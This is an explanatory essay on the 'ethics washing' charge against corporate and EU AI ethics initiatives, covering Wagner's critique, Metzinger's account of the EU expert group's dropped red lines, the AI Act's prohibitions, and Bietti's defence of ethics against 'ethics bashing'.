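# The ethics-washing charge against corporate and governmental AI ethics

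## What ethics washing means, and Ben Wagner's argument

Ethics washing is the display of ethical concern in place of ethical conduct or binding rules. Critics apply the term mostly to artificial intelligence (AI), when a company publishes principles or a government convenes an ethics panel and they suspect the purpose is to delay legislation. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which the biologist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment while saving money on laundry.

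Like a company that greenwashes, a company that ethics-washes may want to look better than it is, but it may also want to keep legislators away. In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019) gave these aims separate names. "Ethics bluewashing" means misleading claims or superficial measures that make an organisation appear more ethical than it is, and "ethics lobbying" means exploiting ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good and necessary legislation. Most writers call both ethics washing, but they disagree on whether it requires an intention to mislead or only a gap between what an organisation professes and what it does. The disagreement affects what evidence is needed, since outsiders can observe conduct but have to infer intentions. Some philosophers now stretch the term to research funding. In Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding*,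 it covers ethicists whose work lends a funder respectability but who have no power to change what the funder does.

The charge took hold as ethical principles for AI were multiplying. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems*. It listed ethics codes at IBM, Microsoft and Google's DeepMind, a set of 23 "Asilomar" principles with hundreds of signatories, and a draft declaration from Montreal. A year later Floridi counted more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics from the previous two years. Companies also set up boards. *How can we know if you are serious* recounts that Google announced an external advisory council on 26 March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles, then dissolved it nine days later after criticism of its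 membership. The members were unpaid volunteers who were to meet four times a year, and Google's developers would have been free to ignore their advice.

### Who can enforce what

Suppose an employer's software rejects a job applicant, and the applicant suspects that it marks down people from immigrant families. If the employer has published a principle of fairness, the applicant can quote it in a complaint or to a newspaper, but the employer decides what the principle means and can drop it. Anti-discrimination law lets the applicant sue, and under data protection law a regulator can investigate and impose penalties.

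Fundamental rights underlie such laws. In the EU, the Charter of Fundamental Rights has had full legal force since 2009. People can rely on it in court, and judges can annul EU legislation that conflicts with it. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law. It affects private companies mostly through ordinary legislation.

Ethics still has a role where the law has gaps. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, judged that existing non-discrimination and data protection law could do a good deal against discriminatory AI if authorities enforced it effectively. But most discrimination statutes cover only listed characteristics such as skin colour, and an AI system may sort people into new classes that match none of them. Until legislators close that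 gap, an ethical principle may be the only standard available. The suspicion of ethics washing arises instead when principles address matters that the law already covers or was about to cover.

### Where the terms come from

Many people know the term from Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who in 2019 used it to criticize the Commission's expert group on AI, of which Metzinger was a member. The term is older, though some, including You On AI Field Guide's *Ethics Washing*, credit Metzinger with inventing it. Wagner (2018) had already used it in the subtitle of *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, and in the first footnote credited it to a talk that Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. It is unclear whether Marsden coined the term or got it from someone else.

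The term "ethics shopping" comes from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which used it to mean choosing a jurisdiction. The group warned that a patchwork of regulation could lead AI work to move to regions with lower ethical standards. Wagner read the passage as a warning about the European Commission's own approach, which is hard to reconcile with the text or the date. The group was criticizing uneven national rules, and the Commission announced its plan for ethics guidelines only on the day the statement came out. The term now usually means choosing, from the many available frameworks, the principles that constrain one least. Floridi defined it as picking and mixing principles to justify what one already does. Floridi also found that the frameworks differ more in wording than in content, which limits the choice somewhat, although loose wording leaves room for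 interpretation.

### Ethics as the new self-regulation

Ben Wagner, then director of a privacy research lab at Vienna University of Economics and Business, argued that "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation.'" In his account, nearly all policy makers agreed that something must be done about technology, but few could say what. Ethics offered an easier alternative to governments that could not or would not regulate, and it gave meaning to schemes in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules.

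Wagner saw this as part of a wider shift away from the state. The Internet Governance Forum, an international meeting on internet policy, has no way to put its discussions into effect, and attempts to give it one have failed. Microsoft had proposed an international body to identify who is behind cyberattacks, in which states would have a minor role. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, proposed one that would include no states.

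From this, Wagner draws his central claim that an ethical framework that lets its owner go beyond the law also offers an opportunity to ignore the law. The claim is surprising because going beyond the law ought to mean obeying it and then doing more. Wagner does not spell out the mechanism, but the example suggests one. A company that presents itself as ethical shifts the discussion from whether it complied with a particular law to whether it is a good company, and most of what is said about that comes from the company itself.

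The example is DeepMind, Google's AI company. In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a public body that runs three hospitals, signed an agreement to share patient records for Streams, an app meant to alert clinicians to acute kidney injury. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), the Trust transferred five years of identifiable records of about 1.6 million people in October 2015, and a live feed continued until September 2017. Nobody sought the patients' consent, and none of them knew about the transfer. The contract also entitled Google and DeepMind to use the data for purposes wider than direct patient care, including developing capabilities for future commercial use.

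According to *Private by default*, the Trust announced the app in February 2016 without describing the volume or nature of the data. The reporter Hal Hodson then revealed the scale of the transfer and that the records would include information about HIV, drug overdoses and abortions. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled in *Royal Free* (2017) that the Trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately informed patients. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer counted at least four failures in *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017).

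The following year, a member of DeepMind's ethics team spoke on a conference panel about ethics. According to Wagner, she repeatedly emphasised how ethically the company was acting, took no responsibility for the data scandal, and attributed the lack of a legal basis to the British government. In an earlier version of his text, quoted in DataEthics' *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation*, Wagner places the panel at the Conference on World Affairs.

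The history is more mixed than Wagner's few lines suggest. The regulator ruled against the Trust, not DeepMind. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, published on DeepMind's website on the day of the ruling, Suleyman and King (2017) stressed that DeepMind had been only a "data processor" acting on the Trust's instructions. That description doesn't fit well with the wide contractual rights the judges later described. But Suleyman and King also conceded that the company had built tools for clinicians and neglected its accountability to patients and the public: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better." So if Wagner reports the panellist's evasions fairly, the panellist admitted less than the company already had.

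The law did not protect these patients especially well either. The regulator could have imposed a penalty of up to £500,000, but instead asked the Trust for an audit and an undertaking to change its practices. A claim for damages on behalf of all 1.6 million people failed in 2024 because that form of action requires every member of the group to have a realistic prospect of success. The Court of Appeal noted that individual patients might still have valid claims if they were not out of time. Still, a regulator with legal powers investigated and demanded changes, which no one could have compelled by citing DeepMind's principles.

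### Rights that nobody can claim yet

Wagner's other example is the European Commission, which invited applications for an expert group on AI in March 2018. The group's tasks included drafting ethics guidelines by the end of the year. The guidelines were to rest on the EU's fundamental rights and build on the European Group on Ethics' statement. In its strategy of 25 April, quoted in *Democracy, human rights and the rule of law by design* (2018), the Commission described them as "a first step" and promised due regard to the Charter.

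Wagner asked the obvious question. The Charter was already law, so why not simply call for its implementation in digital technologies? The detour through ethics also altered the content. The European Group on Ethics had proposed nine principles, some of which, such as human dignity, match Charter rights. Wagner objected that they brought in sustainability, "completely unrelated" to fundamental rights, and left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights. (On sustainability the objection is too strong, since Article 37 of the Charter deals with environmental protection and sustainable development.)

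Wagner's more serious concern was what happens to a right when officials restate it as an ethical commitment. It becomes a "potential" right, and if a company violates it, the person affected has no legal recourse under the guidelines. The Commission did hint at stricter regulation, which put companies in what political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy, where they are expected to behave well because the state might otherwise legislate. But it did not say under what conditions it would act or what the law would contain. Wagner inferred that companies would have to break the commitments often and publicly before the Commission made them binding. This has an absurd implication, and Wagner asks whether someone who cares about these rights should violate them frequently to hasten the law.

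Some of this can be answered. Because the Charter mostly reaches companies through legislation, a call to implement it would still have required the Commission to draft laws, and guidelines might reasonably come out sooner. The European Group on Ethics wanted its principles to serve as a basis for legislative action and asked for "efficient mechanisms of binding law". When the expert group published its draft guidelines in December 2018, they were not meant to replace regulation, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI due to be finalised*. Such disclaimers are easy to make, though, and they do not answer Wagner's best point, because they did not specify what would trigger a law.

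### Six criteria for "thick" ethics

Wagner does not reject ethics. The chapter allows that many people who work on the ethics of technology think long and hard about it, and it treats law and ethics as parallel influences on behaviour that can meet in the design of a product, for instance when engineers build privacy in from the start. This separates Wagner from the "ethics bashing" that Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, later criticised. What Wagner wanted was a way to tell serious ("thick") approaches from "thin" ones, and Wagner proposed six conditions as a minimum:

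1. All relevant stakeholders take part early and regularly. Asking them for comments once the decisions are made would not be enough.
2. Someone independent and outside the organisation has a mechanism for overseeing it. The overseer need not be a public body.
3. The organisation makes its decisions transparently and shows why it took them, so that others can compare the reasons with the principles.
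4. It keeps a stable list of standards and can plausibly justify choosing these values and rights over others. This is the condition that bears most directly on ethics shopping, because a shopper's list changes when it becomes inconvenient.
5. Ethics does not take the place of fundamental rights or human rights. An organisation may promise more than those rights require, but it may not offer the promise instead of them.
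6. The organisation states clearly how its commitments relate to existing law, and in particular what happens when the two conflict. Had DeepMind done so, its panellist would have had an answer ready about the missing legal basis.

The conditions are sensible, and an outsider could check most of them without guessing at anyone's motives. But Wagner does not say how early participation must start or how much power an overseer needs, so Google's short-lived council could have claimed to satisfy a lenient reading of the oversight condition.

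Wagner also did not apply the conditions with much care. In a five-page chapter of an edited volume, he says that DeepMind and the Commission both failed to meet many of them, but he doesn't go through either case condition by condition. The results would have been mixed. Suleyman and King admitted that DeepMind had done too little to let patients shape its work, which counts against it on participation, but they also reported that nine independent reviewers were scrutinising its health division. The Commission had promised a wide consultation. Wagner's closest example of a thick approach is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is a law, so he gives no example of a voluntary framework that meets the conditions.

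Two examples are also weak evidence for a claim about technology policy in general, and neither shows ethics replacing law. In the DeepMind case, a data protection statute applied throughout, a regulator enforced it, and the talk of ethics that Wagner objects to came afterwards. In the Commission's case, Wagner was writing before the guidelines existed. The chapter argues well that ethics can stand in for regulation, and explains how. To show that this had happened, Wagner would have needed an example of a law that officials shelved or weakened because voluntary principles were available, and in 2018 the Commission had not yet proposed a general law on AI.

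## Thomas Metzinger's accusation against the European Union's expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the expert group whose guidelines Wagner had criticised in advance. It asked the 52 members first to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and then to advise the EU and its member states on policy and investment, including whether AI needed new laws. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, described its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

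The group published its guidelines on 8 April 2019. They define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and derive four ethical principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and what it is for). From these principles, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) derives seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. A checklist turns the requirements into questions for developers.

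Some of the guidelines are quite specific, but they have no legal force. Under the guidelines, developers should assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they build it, and people should be able to demand an explanation when a system has a decisive impact on their lives.

Half of the guidelines' 52 authors came from industry. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Google, Nokia, Airbus and IBM, or 26 with lobbying associations, and only four experts in ethics. The software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own AI expert, the lobbying association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection. The digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a seat itself, complained in *Laying down the law on AI* of a majority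 of business representatives, though they made up exactly half. According to Smuha, the Commission wanted companies involved because they would have to apply the guidelines voluntarily. That is a good reason to include some companies, but it hardly justifies about six times as many company representatives as ethicists.

### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger had the job of drafting the red lines with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. They held several workshops and drew up a list of things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automated identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are.

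According to Metzinger, many industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

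This account comes from two members who lost the argument, but documents support part of it. According to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, an earlier leaked draft contained a list of "Red Lines", uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft that the High-Level Expert Group on AI published on 18 December 2018, the corresponding section covers "critical concerns", with a note that members could not agree how far these areas raised concerns at all. The red lines were therefore removed before the public consultation began, so public comments cannot have been the reason. The documents do not identify who asked for the change. Bergmann also took part in the drafting, so it is too simple to describe the dispute as companies against ethicists.

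The content changed as well as the label. On citizen scoring, the December draft mainly calls for transparency and a way to opt out, but another passage states that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". The matching paragraph of the final guidelines lacks that sentence. On autonomous weapons, the draft raises fundamental objections and supports the European Parliament's call for a binding position, but adds that such weapons can reduce collateral damage, "e.g. saving selectively children".

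Metzinger concluded that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. This slightly overstates the case because, as Smuha points out, the final guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development of the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger concedes in his own slides on the guidelines that such situations can arise. Something was still lost, because the final text leaves the developer to judge whether its product is one of the cases without an acceptable trade-off. With a red line against citizen scoring, a developer would know beforehand that it may not build the product.

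### The quarrel over long-term risks

The group also removed a section on long-term risks. Different people were behind this deletion and the removal of the red lines, but Metzinger conflated the two. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes his complaint that the substance of the guidelines had been "destroyed" at the level of "long-term risks, concrete applications, and case studies".

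The December draft had discussed AI with conscious experience, AI that makes its own moral judgments, and AI that improves itself without supervision and could drift away from human values. It said that such developments might be very unlikely but could do very great harm, so it recommended investing in research to reduce the uncertainty. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who had also wanted to advise Google on its ethics council, threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in. Smuha does not mention a threat, but she reports that members argued about the subject until the last hour of their last meeting and that opinions often did not divide by stakeholder group. The final guidelines kept only a footnote saying that some members saw long-term risks here and many others considered this unrealistic.

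As evidence of ethics washing, this episode is weak. Klöver and Fanta report no company behind the threat, and an academic may sincerely think that speculation about superintelligence distracts from harms that people suffer now. Whether the sceptics were right is another matter. The EU's AI Act of 2024 obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its Recital 110 mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. Legislators thus took up in 2024 some of what the group had reduced to a footnote in 2019. (Artificial consciousness, which worried Metzinger particularly, is still missing.)

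### What Metzinger accused the group of

Metzinger criticized the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as they came out. In the op-ed, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also "the best in the world on the subject". China and the United States had nothing comparable, and he thought the guidelines' legal anchoring in European values was excellent.

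In slides from March 2019, which the European Parliament published, Metzinger defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid, deter from or substitute for policy making or regulation. This definition requires intent, so feeble guidelines do not qualify unless somebody wanted the debate to delay regulation. Metzinger believed that companies did want this, and that politicians sometimes joined in. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he extended the charge to Facebook's gift of $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich. Christoph Lütge, the head of the centre, answered that it had no obligation to Facebook and that, whatever a company's motives, "what counts for ethics is the outcome".

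In the op-ed, Metzinger also attacked the idea of trustworthy AI. He argued that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, so applying the word to machines is "conceptual nonsense". He also thought it harmful, because good, robust AI makes a dishonest company or government more effective at behaving unethically. He inferred that the phrase was about developing future markets, and that ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

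He is right about machines, but the group answered this objection in a paragraph it added after the consultation. That paragraph, which Smuha cites, extends trustworthiness to everyone who develops, deploys or uses a system. A confused phrase is also weak evidence of a commercial motive, since people can be sincerely confused. And Metzinger himself came to like the commercial idea. He told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine on higher education, that the basic European idea was "goldrichtig" (exactly right) and that ethically trustworthy technology might set Europe apart from its competitors.

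Metzinger represented the European University Association in the group, and universities had their own interest in how the Commission divided its money and attention. In his slides he proposed spending 12.5 percent of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network across all European universities. His criticism of the industry members may still be correct, but it did not come from a neutral observer.

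### The case for the guidelines

Smuha defends the guidelines as one part of a larger plan. The Commission had told the group to write something non-binding, and expert groups have no power to make law. Many EU laws already applied to AI, the Commission was speeding up its review of several of them, and nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. Commenters complained that the December draft blurred ethics and law, and some suspected ethics washing. In response, the group appointed a small legal task force to review the text. The final version separates lawfulness from ethics and repeats that the guidelines are not meant to replace or deter regulation.

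The argument from the mandate defends the members better than it defends the Commission, which chose to begin with ethics. The group's second report, published on 26 June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, is better evidence against the accusation. In it, the group called for exploring binding rules on the "critical concerns" and for considering mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight of AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) reported that the group also urged caution about mass surveillance and recommended requiring anyone who deploys an AI system to disclose that it is not human. The group had thus returned to two subjects from Metzinger's list, this time in advice to legislators, so if the industry members had joined to prevent regulation, they did not fully succeed.

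Smuha also notes that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. Every member, including Metzinger, signed, although each had the right to write a dissenting opinion. But consensus favours those who want something left out, because a red line needs everyone's agreement and a large bloc can block it by refusing. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but industry held half the seats, so a vote would not easily have overcome its objections.

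Access Now defended the guidelines only in part. It expected the later move to regulation to be easier because the guidelines' principles rest on the Charter of Fundamental Rights. This partly answers Wagner's worry that restating a right as ethics weakens it. But Access Now considered the guidelines a first step that would never be enough alone, and it asked the Commission to set red lines.

### The four red lines in the AI Act

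The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Comparing them with Metzinger and Bergmann's list shows which items on the list the Act prohibits.

| Drafted red line | Rule in the AI Act | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | None | The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. |
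| Citizen scoring | Article 5 bans scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, by companies as well as authorities. | The ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. |
| Identification by face recognition | Article 5 bans real-time identification at a distance in public spaces for law enforcement. | Police may still use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Identification from recorded footage is "high-risk" but legal. |
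| AI that hides what it is | Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. | The duty lapses where this is obvious, and for certain systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. |

None of these is a red line in Metzinger's sense, because each rule leaves room for judgment or exempts someone. The face recognition rule has the widest gaps, and the German Science Media Center (2024) noted that negotiators announced the restrictions and then partly softened them. The EU treaties, which predate the lobbying, can explain the absence of a rule on weapons, since they leave national security to the member states.

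The Act is nonetheless stricter than the December 2018 draft, which tolerated some citizen scoring if people could opt out. It bans the worst forms even when people consent, and a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Industry members may have won the argument over the guidelines, but the Act still made these practices illegal.

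Recital 27 of the Act recalls the guidelines, describes their seven requirements as non-binding principles, and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Recitals explain a law without creating duties. But several of the requirements, including human oversight, data governance, transparency and robustness, have close counterparts among the Act's binding duties for high-risk systems. Access Now had hoped for roughly this path from ethics to law. The Act still leaves environmental well-being, however, largely to voluntary codes.

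### Did the guidelines delay the law?

Klöver and Fanta report one interruption, in November 2018, when the group suspended its discussion of laws because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. This suited Digitaleurope, which opposed stricter rules. The suspension seems to have caused little delay, since the second report, which Freshfields had expected in May 2019, appeared in late June.

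The trial of the checklist looks more like a means of delay. It ran until December 2019, and Smuha praised it as a way to learn "rather than rushing into a regulatory process". But in February 2020, months before the group finished the checklist, the Commission published a White Paper that set out options for a law. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher in Vienna and fellow member, complained that the Commission had ignored the group's work and published "without even waiting for our final results". They concluded that the few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They also thought the White Paper was vague, too lenient outside a few high-risk sectors, and silent on autonomous weapons. But they singled out the plan to check AI systems before their sale in Europe, which was a plan for binding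 law, as its strongest proposal. Their complaint that the ethicists were used as decoration fits badly with the complaint about delay, because a Commission that wanted to use ethics to play for time would have waited for the group to finish.

The legislation was still delayed. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised it within 100 days of taking office, or by March 2020, but the proposal came 13 months later. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as sorting job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Most of the guidelines' requirements will thus have gone more than eight years without their binding counterparts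 in the Act. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that this ban had come into effect.

In the EU, voluntary ethics did not replace law. It is harder to say whether it delayed or weakened the law, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the Commission had skipped the guidelines and started drafting in 2018. Evidence that officials cited the guidelines as a reason to wait would help, but the Commission justified the 2026 postponement mainly by the late arrival of technical standards, which has little to do with ethics. The Act's dates also don't show whether authorities could have enforced older laws more vigorously in the meantime. Ramak Molavi Vasse'i (2019) complained of delayed enforcement in the subtitle of *The Ethical Guidelines for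 Trustworthy AI*, "A Procrastination of Effective Law Enforcement".

The guidelines may even have helped bring about binding law, since their own authors publicly called them too weak, which gave supporters of legislation a useful argument. In his op-ed, Metzinger called on the next Commission to develop the red lines that the group had dropped, and Access Now and BEUC pressed for legislation as soon as the guidelines appeared.

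## Elettra Bietti's objection to dismissing ethics

Elettra Bietti thought critics who wanted to restrain technology companies went too far if they dismissed ethics as useless and demanded laws instead, however tempting that was after cases like the expert group's. Bietti, then a doctoral student at Harvard Law School and formerly a competition lawyer in London and Brussels, presented her argument at a computer science conference in 2020. She revised it for *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*.

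Bietti argues that companies misuse ethics when, for example, they hire philosophers who have little power over policy, or pay for research on "fair" algorithms while cutting research on what those algorithms do to society. Some critics then dismiss ethics itself as a poor substitute for law or justice, and Bietti calls this dismissal ethics bashing. She thinks the two errors are related because both treat ethics only as a means to an end. Companies value ethics for the reputation it brings, and critics reject it because they see only that use.

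Against both companies and critics, Bietti distinguishes the instrumental value of ethics, which lies in its results, from its intrinsic value as an honest attempt to find out what is right. Ethics can have both kinds of value, but she argues that the more other aims drive the inquiry, the less valuable it is to society. Her parallel between companies and critics is a little forced, because a critic can judge an ethics board by its results without holding any view about ethics in general, and people harmed by an algorithm have good reason to care about results first.

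### Three misunderstandings

In the 2020 version, Bietti traces ethics bashing to three misunderstandings. One is that ethics is only a façade for bad behaviour. The human rights lawyer Philip Alston joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics", which he saw companies using in place of human rights law. Bietti replies that what companies call ethics may have nothing ethical in it. Anyone who condemns a sham ethics board is also making a moral judgement, and so relies on ethics.

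Bietti also argues that philosophy does not compete with politics and organizing. A central topic at the 2019 meeting of the conference where she later presented her paper was the contrast between narrow "ethics", concerned with individuals and product design, and broad "justice". Bietti agrees that much corporate ethics is too narrow. But she argues that ethics is an empty exercise if it ignores inequality and exploitation, so calling justice superior to ethics makes little sense.

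Bietti makes a similar complaint about people who oppose ethics to law. Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, had asked which AI challenges society can safely leave to ethics and which need enforceable, democratically made rules. Bietti sees legal positivism in his question, the view that what the law is does not depend on whether it is morally good. She prefers the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that judges and lawyers cannot interpret law without moral commitments. This is her weakest argument, because Nemitz's question is about enforcement. Even if Dworkin is right, a company has to obey a court ruling but can ignore an ethical argument. Positivists don't have to dismiss ethics either. The positivist H. L. A. Hart separated law from morality partly so that people could see when a valid law was too wicked to obey.

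The last misunderstanding Bietti addresses is that philosophy is detached from practical concerns. Critics of philosophy have a good example in the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It turned the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills fewer people, into a game about self-driving cars. The researchers hoped to derive guidelines for programming cars from the players' combined answers. Bietti accepts the criticism that this simplified and misused a way of reasoning meant for particular cases. She recommends more philosophy, with closer attention to context. She points to Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy, which spells out what abstract privacy norms require in particular settings and has guided practitioners.

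### Inquiry, boards and codes

Bietti uses "ethics" to mean a mode of inquiry in which people state their reasons, test them against objections and revise their views. Institutions such as boards and codes may or may not involve such inquiry. Her example is inquiry into surveillance. One objection to surveillance is that people who fear being watched censor themselves and develop less freely, another is that the data can be used to discriminate, and a third is that covert watching fails to respect people as equals.

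These objections lead to different policies. Someone moved by the first might accept profiling that helps people find good work, provided everyone benefits equally. Someone worried about discrimination would want rules that reduce it, and someone who sees surveillance as disrespectful might want to ban it. No company can impose a ban on its competitors, so that person's ethical reasoning leads to the need for law. Bietti concludes that morality requires effective laws and outside checks on machine learning, especially where it affects vulnerable people.

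She then turns the same method on corporate ethics, arguing first that it changes little. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software in June 2020, but Bietti attributes the decision to political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not to IBM's internal ethics process. She also argues that corporate ethics ends its inquiry too early. An in-house ethicist may point out that a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with black faces, but fixing the error rate leaves open whether the police should use the system at all. An ethicist who is not allowed to ask that question is not doing full ethical inquiry, however sincere they are.

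Her remaining complaint applies even to corporate ethics that does some good. Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, decides whether particular posts may stay up. Bietti grants that the board may make moderation more transparent, but she thinks it draws attention away from the algorithms that choose what users see, which Facebook can still design as it likes. The public may believe that somebody has dealt with the problem.

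### Google's external council

Bietti opens with Google's external council of 2019. *How can we know if you are serious* quotes the announcement, in which Google's Kent Walker wrote that the council would consider hard questions arising under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and provide "diverse perspectives". Its members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April, employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia and Hate published a petition demanding her removal because she opposed LGBT rights. Bietti counts 2,556 signatures. Google closed the whole council on 4 April.

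Many commentators called this ethics washing, and much of the case supports them. Google gained publicity from a council that had no power over its products, and dropped it as soon as the publicity turned bad. It is less clear which law the council was supposed to delay, so the case looks less like what Floridi calls ethics lobbying than like what he calls bluewashing, which makes a company appear better than it is.

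The petition was about who sat on the council. Bietti thinks it matters at least as much whether a board can constrain what a company does for profit, which the protest did not address. If Google had replaced James, the petition would have succeeded, but the council would have been as powerless as before. Although Bietti does not say so, the episode also included some real ethical inquiry by employees with no official role in ethics, who gave public reasons for opposing their employer's decision and changed it within days.

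### Who decides what counts as ethics

Ben Green, who edited the special issue, doubts that defining ethics well is enough. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), he argues that people dispute what "ethics" involves and who gets to define it, though hardly anyone disputes that it is good to be ethical. In technology circles the word can mean moral justice, corporate values, legal risk or compliance, and companies can promote the meaning that suits them by funding scholars and conferences. Green cites an ethnography by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, who routinely heard people at Silicon Valley ethics events describe ethics as self-regulation needed to "stave off" government regulation. This is better evidence of intent than most of what critics offer, although it covers what people said at events and not what particular companies decided.

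Green draws a comparison with the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the participants treated what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could judge. Green sees a similarity to the removal of the red lines from the European guidelines. He warns defenders of moral philosophy that they may lend respectability to superficial corporate ethics, and warns critics that they lose useful arguments if they surrender the word "ethics" to companies. The first warning applies to Bietti because her insistence that real ethics is inquiry cannot make the public understand the word that way.

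In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, Gijs van Maanen (2022) accepts Bietti's point that a company's use of ethics is not the same as ethics, but asks why ethics is so easy to abuse. Van Maanen blames its preoccupation with principles, which a company can adopt without changing anything. Van Maanen draws on Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served on an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. The commissioners usually agreed on what to do in a specific case, but began to disagree when they discussed the principles behind their answers.

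Van Maanen would therefore begin with questions about a particular situation, adapted from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss: who does what to whom and for whose benefit, when is the right time to act, what makes the arrangement seem legitimate, and with whom should one act? A campaigner who started with these questions would look at the market before trying to persuade Amazon, for example, to stop selling smart speakers because they damage the environment. If Amazon stopped, Google or another company would take over the market, so persuading a single firm on moral grounds achieves little.

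Van Maanen also wants ethicists to call this work "politics", which companies would find harder to use for public relations. The questions are more useful than the new name. Green describes how companies have taken over the language of social movements, which were political from the start. Phan (2022) observes in *Economies of Virtue* that more and more scholars disavow the term "AI ethics", but the public still thinks that is roughly what they do.

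Daniela Tafani is less willing than Bietti to defend AI ethics. Her *What's Wrong with AI Ethics Narratives* argues that these narratives present technology as inevitable and as the solution to social problems, which suits the large companies' business model. They let companies escape legal regulation, keep a good reputation and carry on as before. Even people who notice the abuse find it hard to think outside the framework, partly because others accuse them of Luddism. Bietti similarly warns that corporate ethics can freeze the public's imagination. But Tafani's argument is about the stories told in the name of ethics, so it does not affect Bietti's surveillance example.

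Law also has weaknesses that its advocates tend to overlook. In the same special issue as Bietti, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that industry can capture law as well as ethics, and that the harms of technology did not arise from an absence of law, since existing law helped create the institutions and business practices that people now want it to restrain. Someone who turns from ethics to law still has to ask which laws to use and whose interests they serve.

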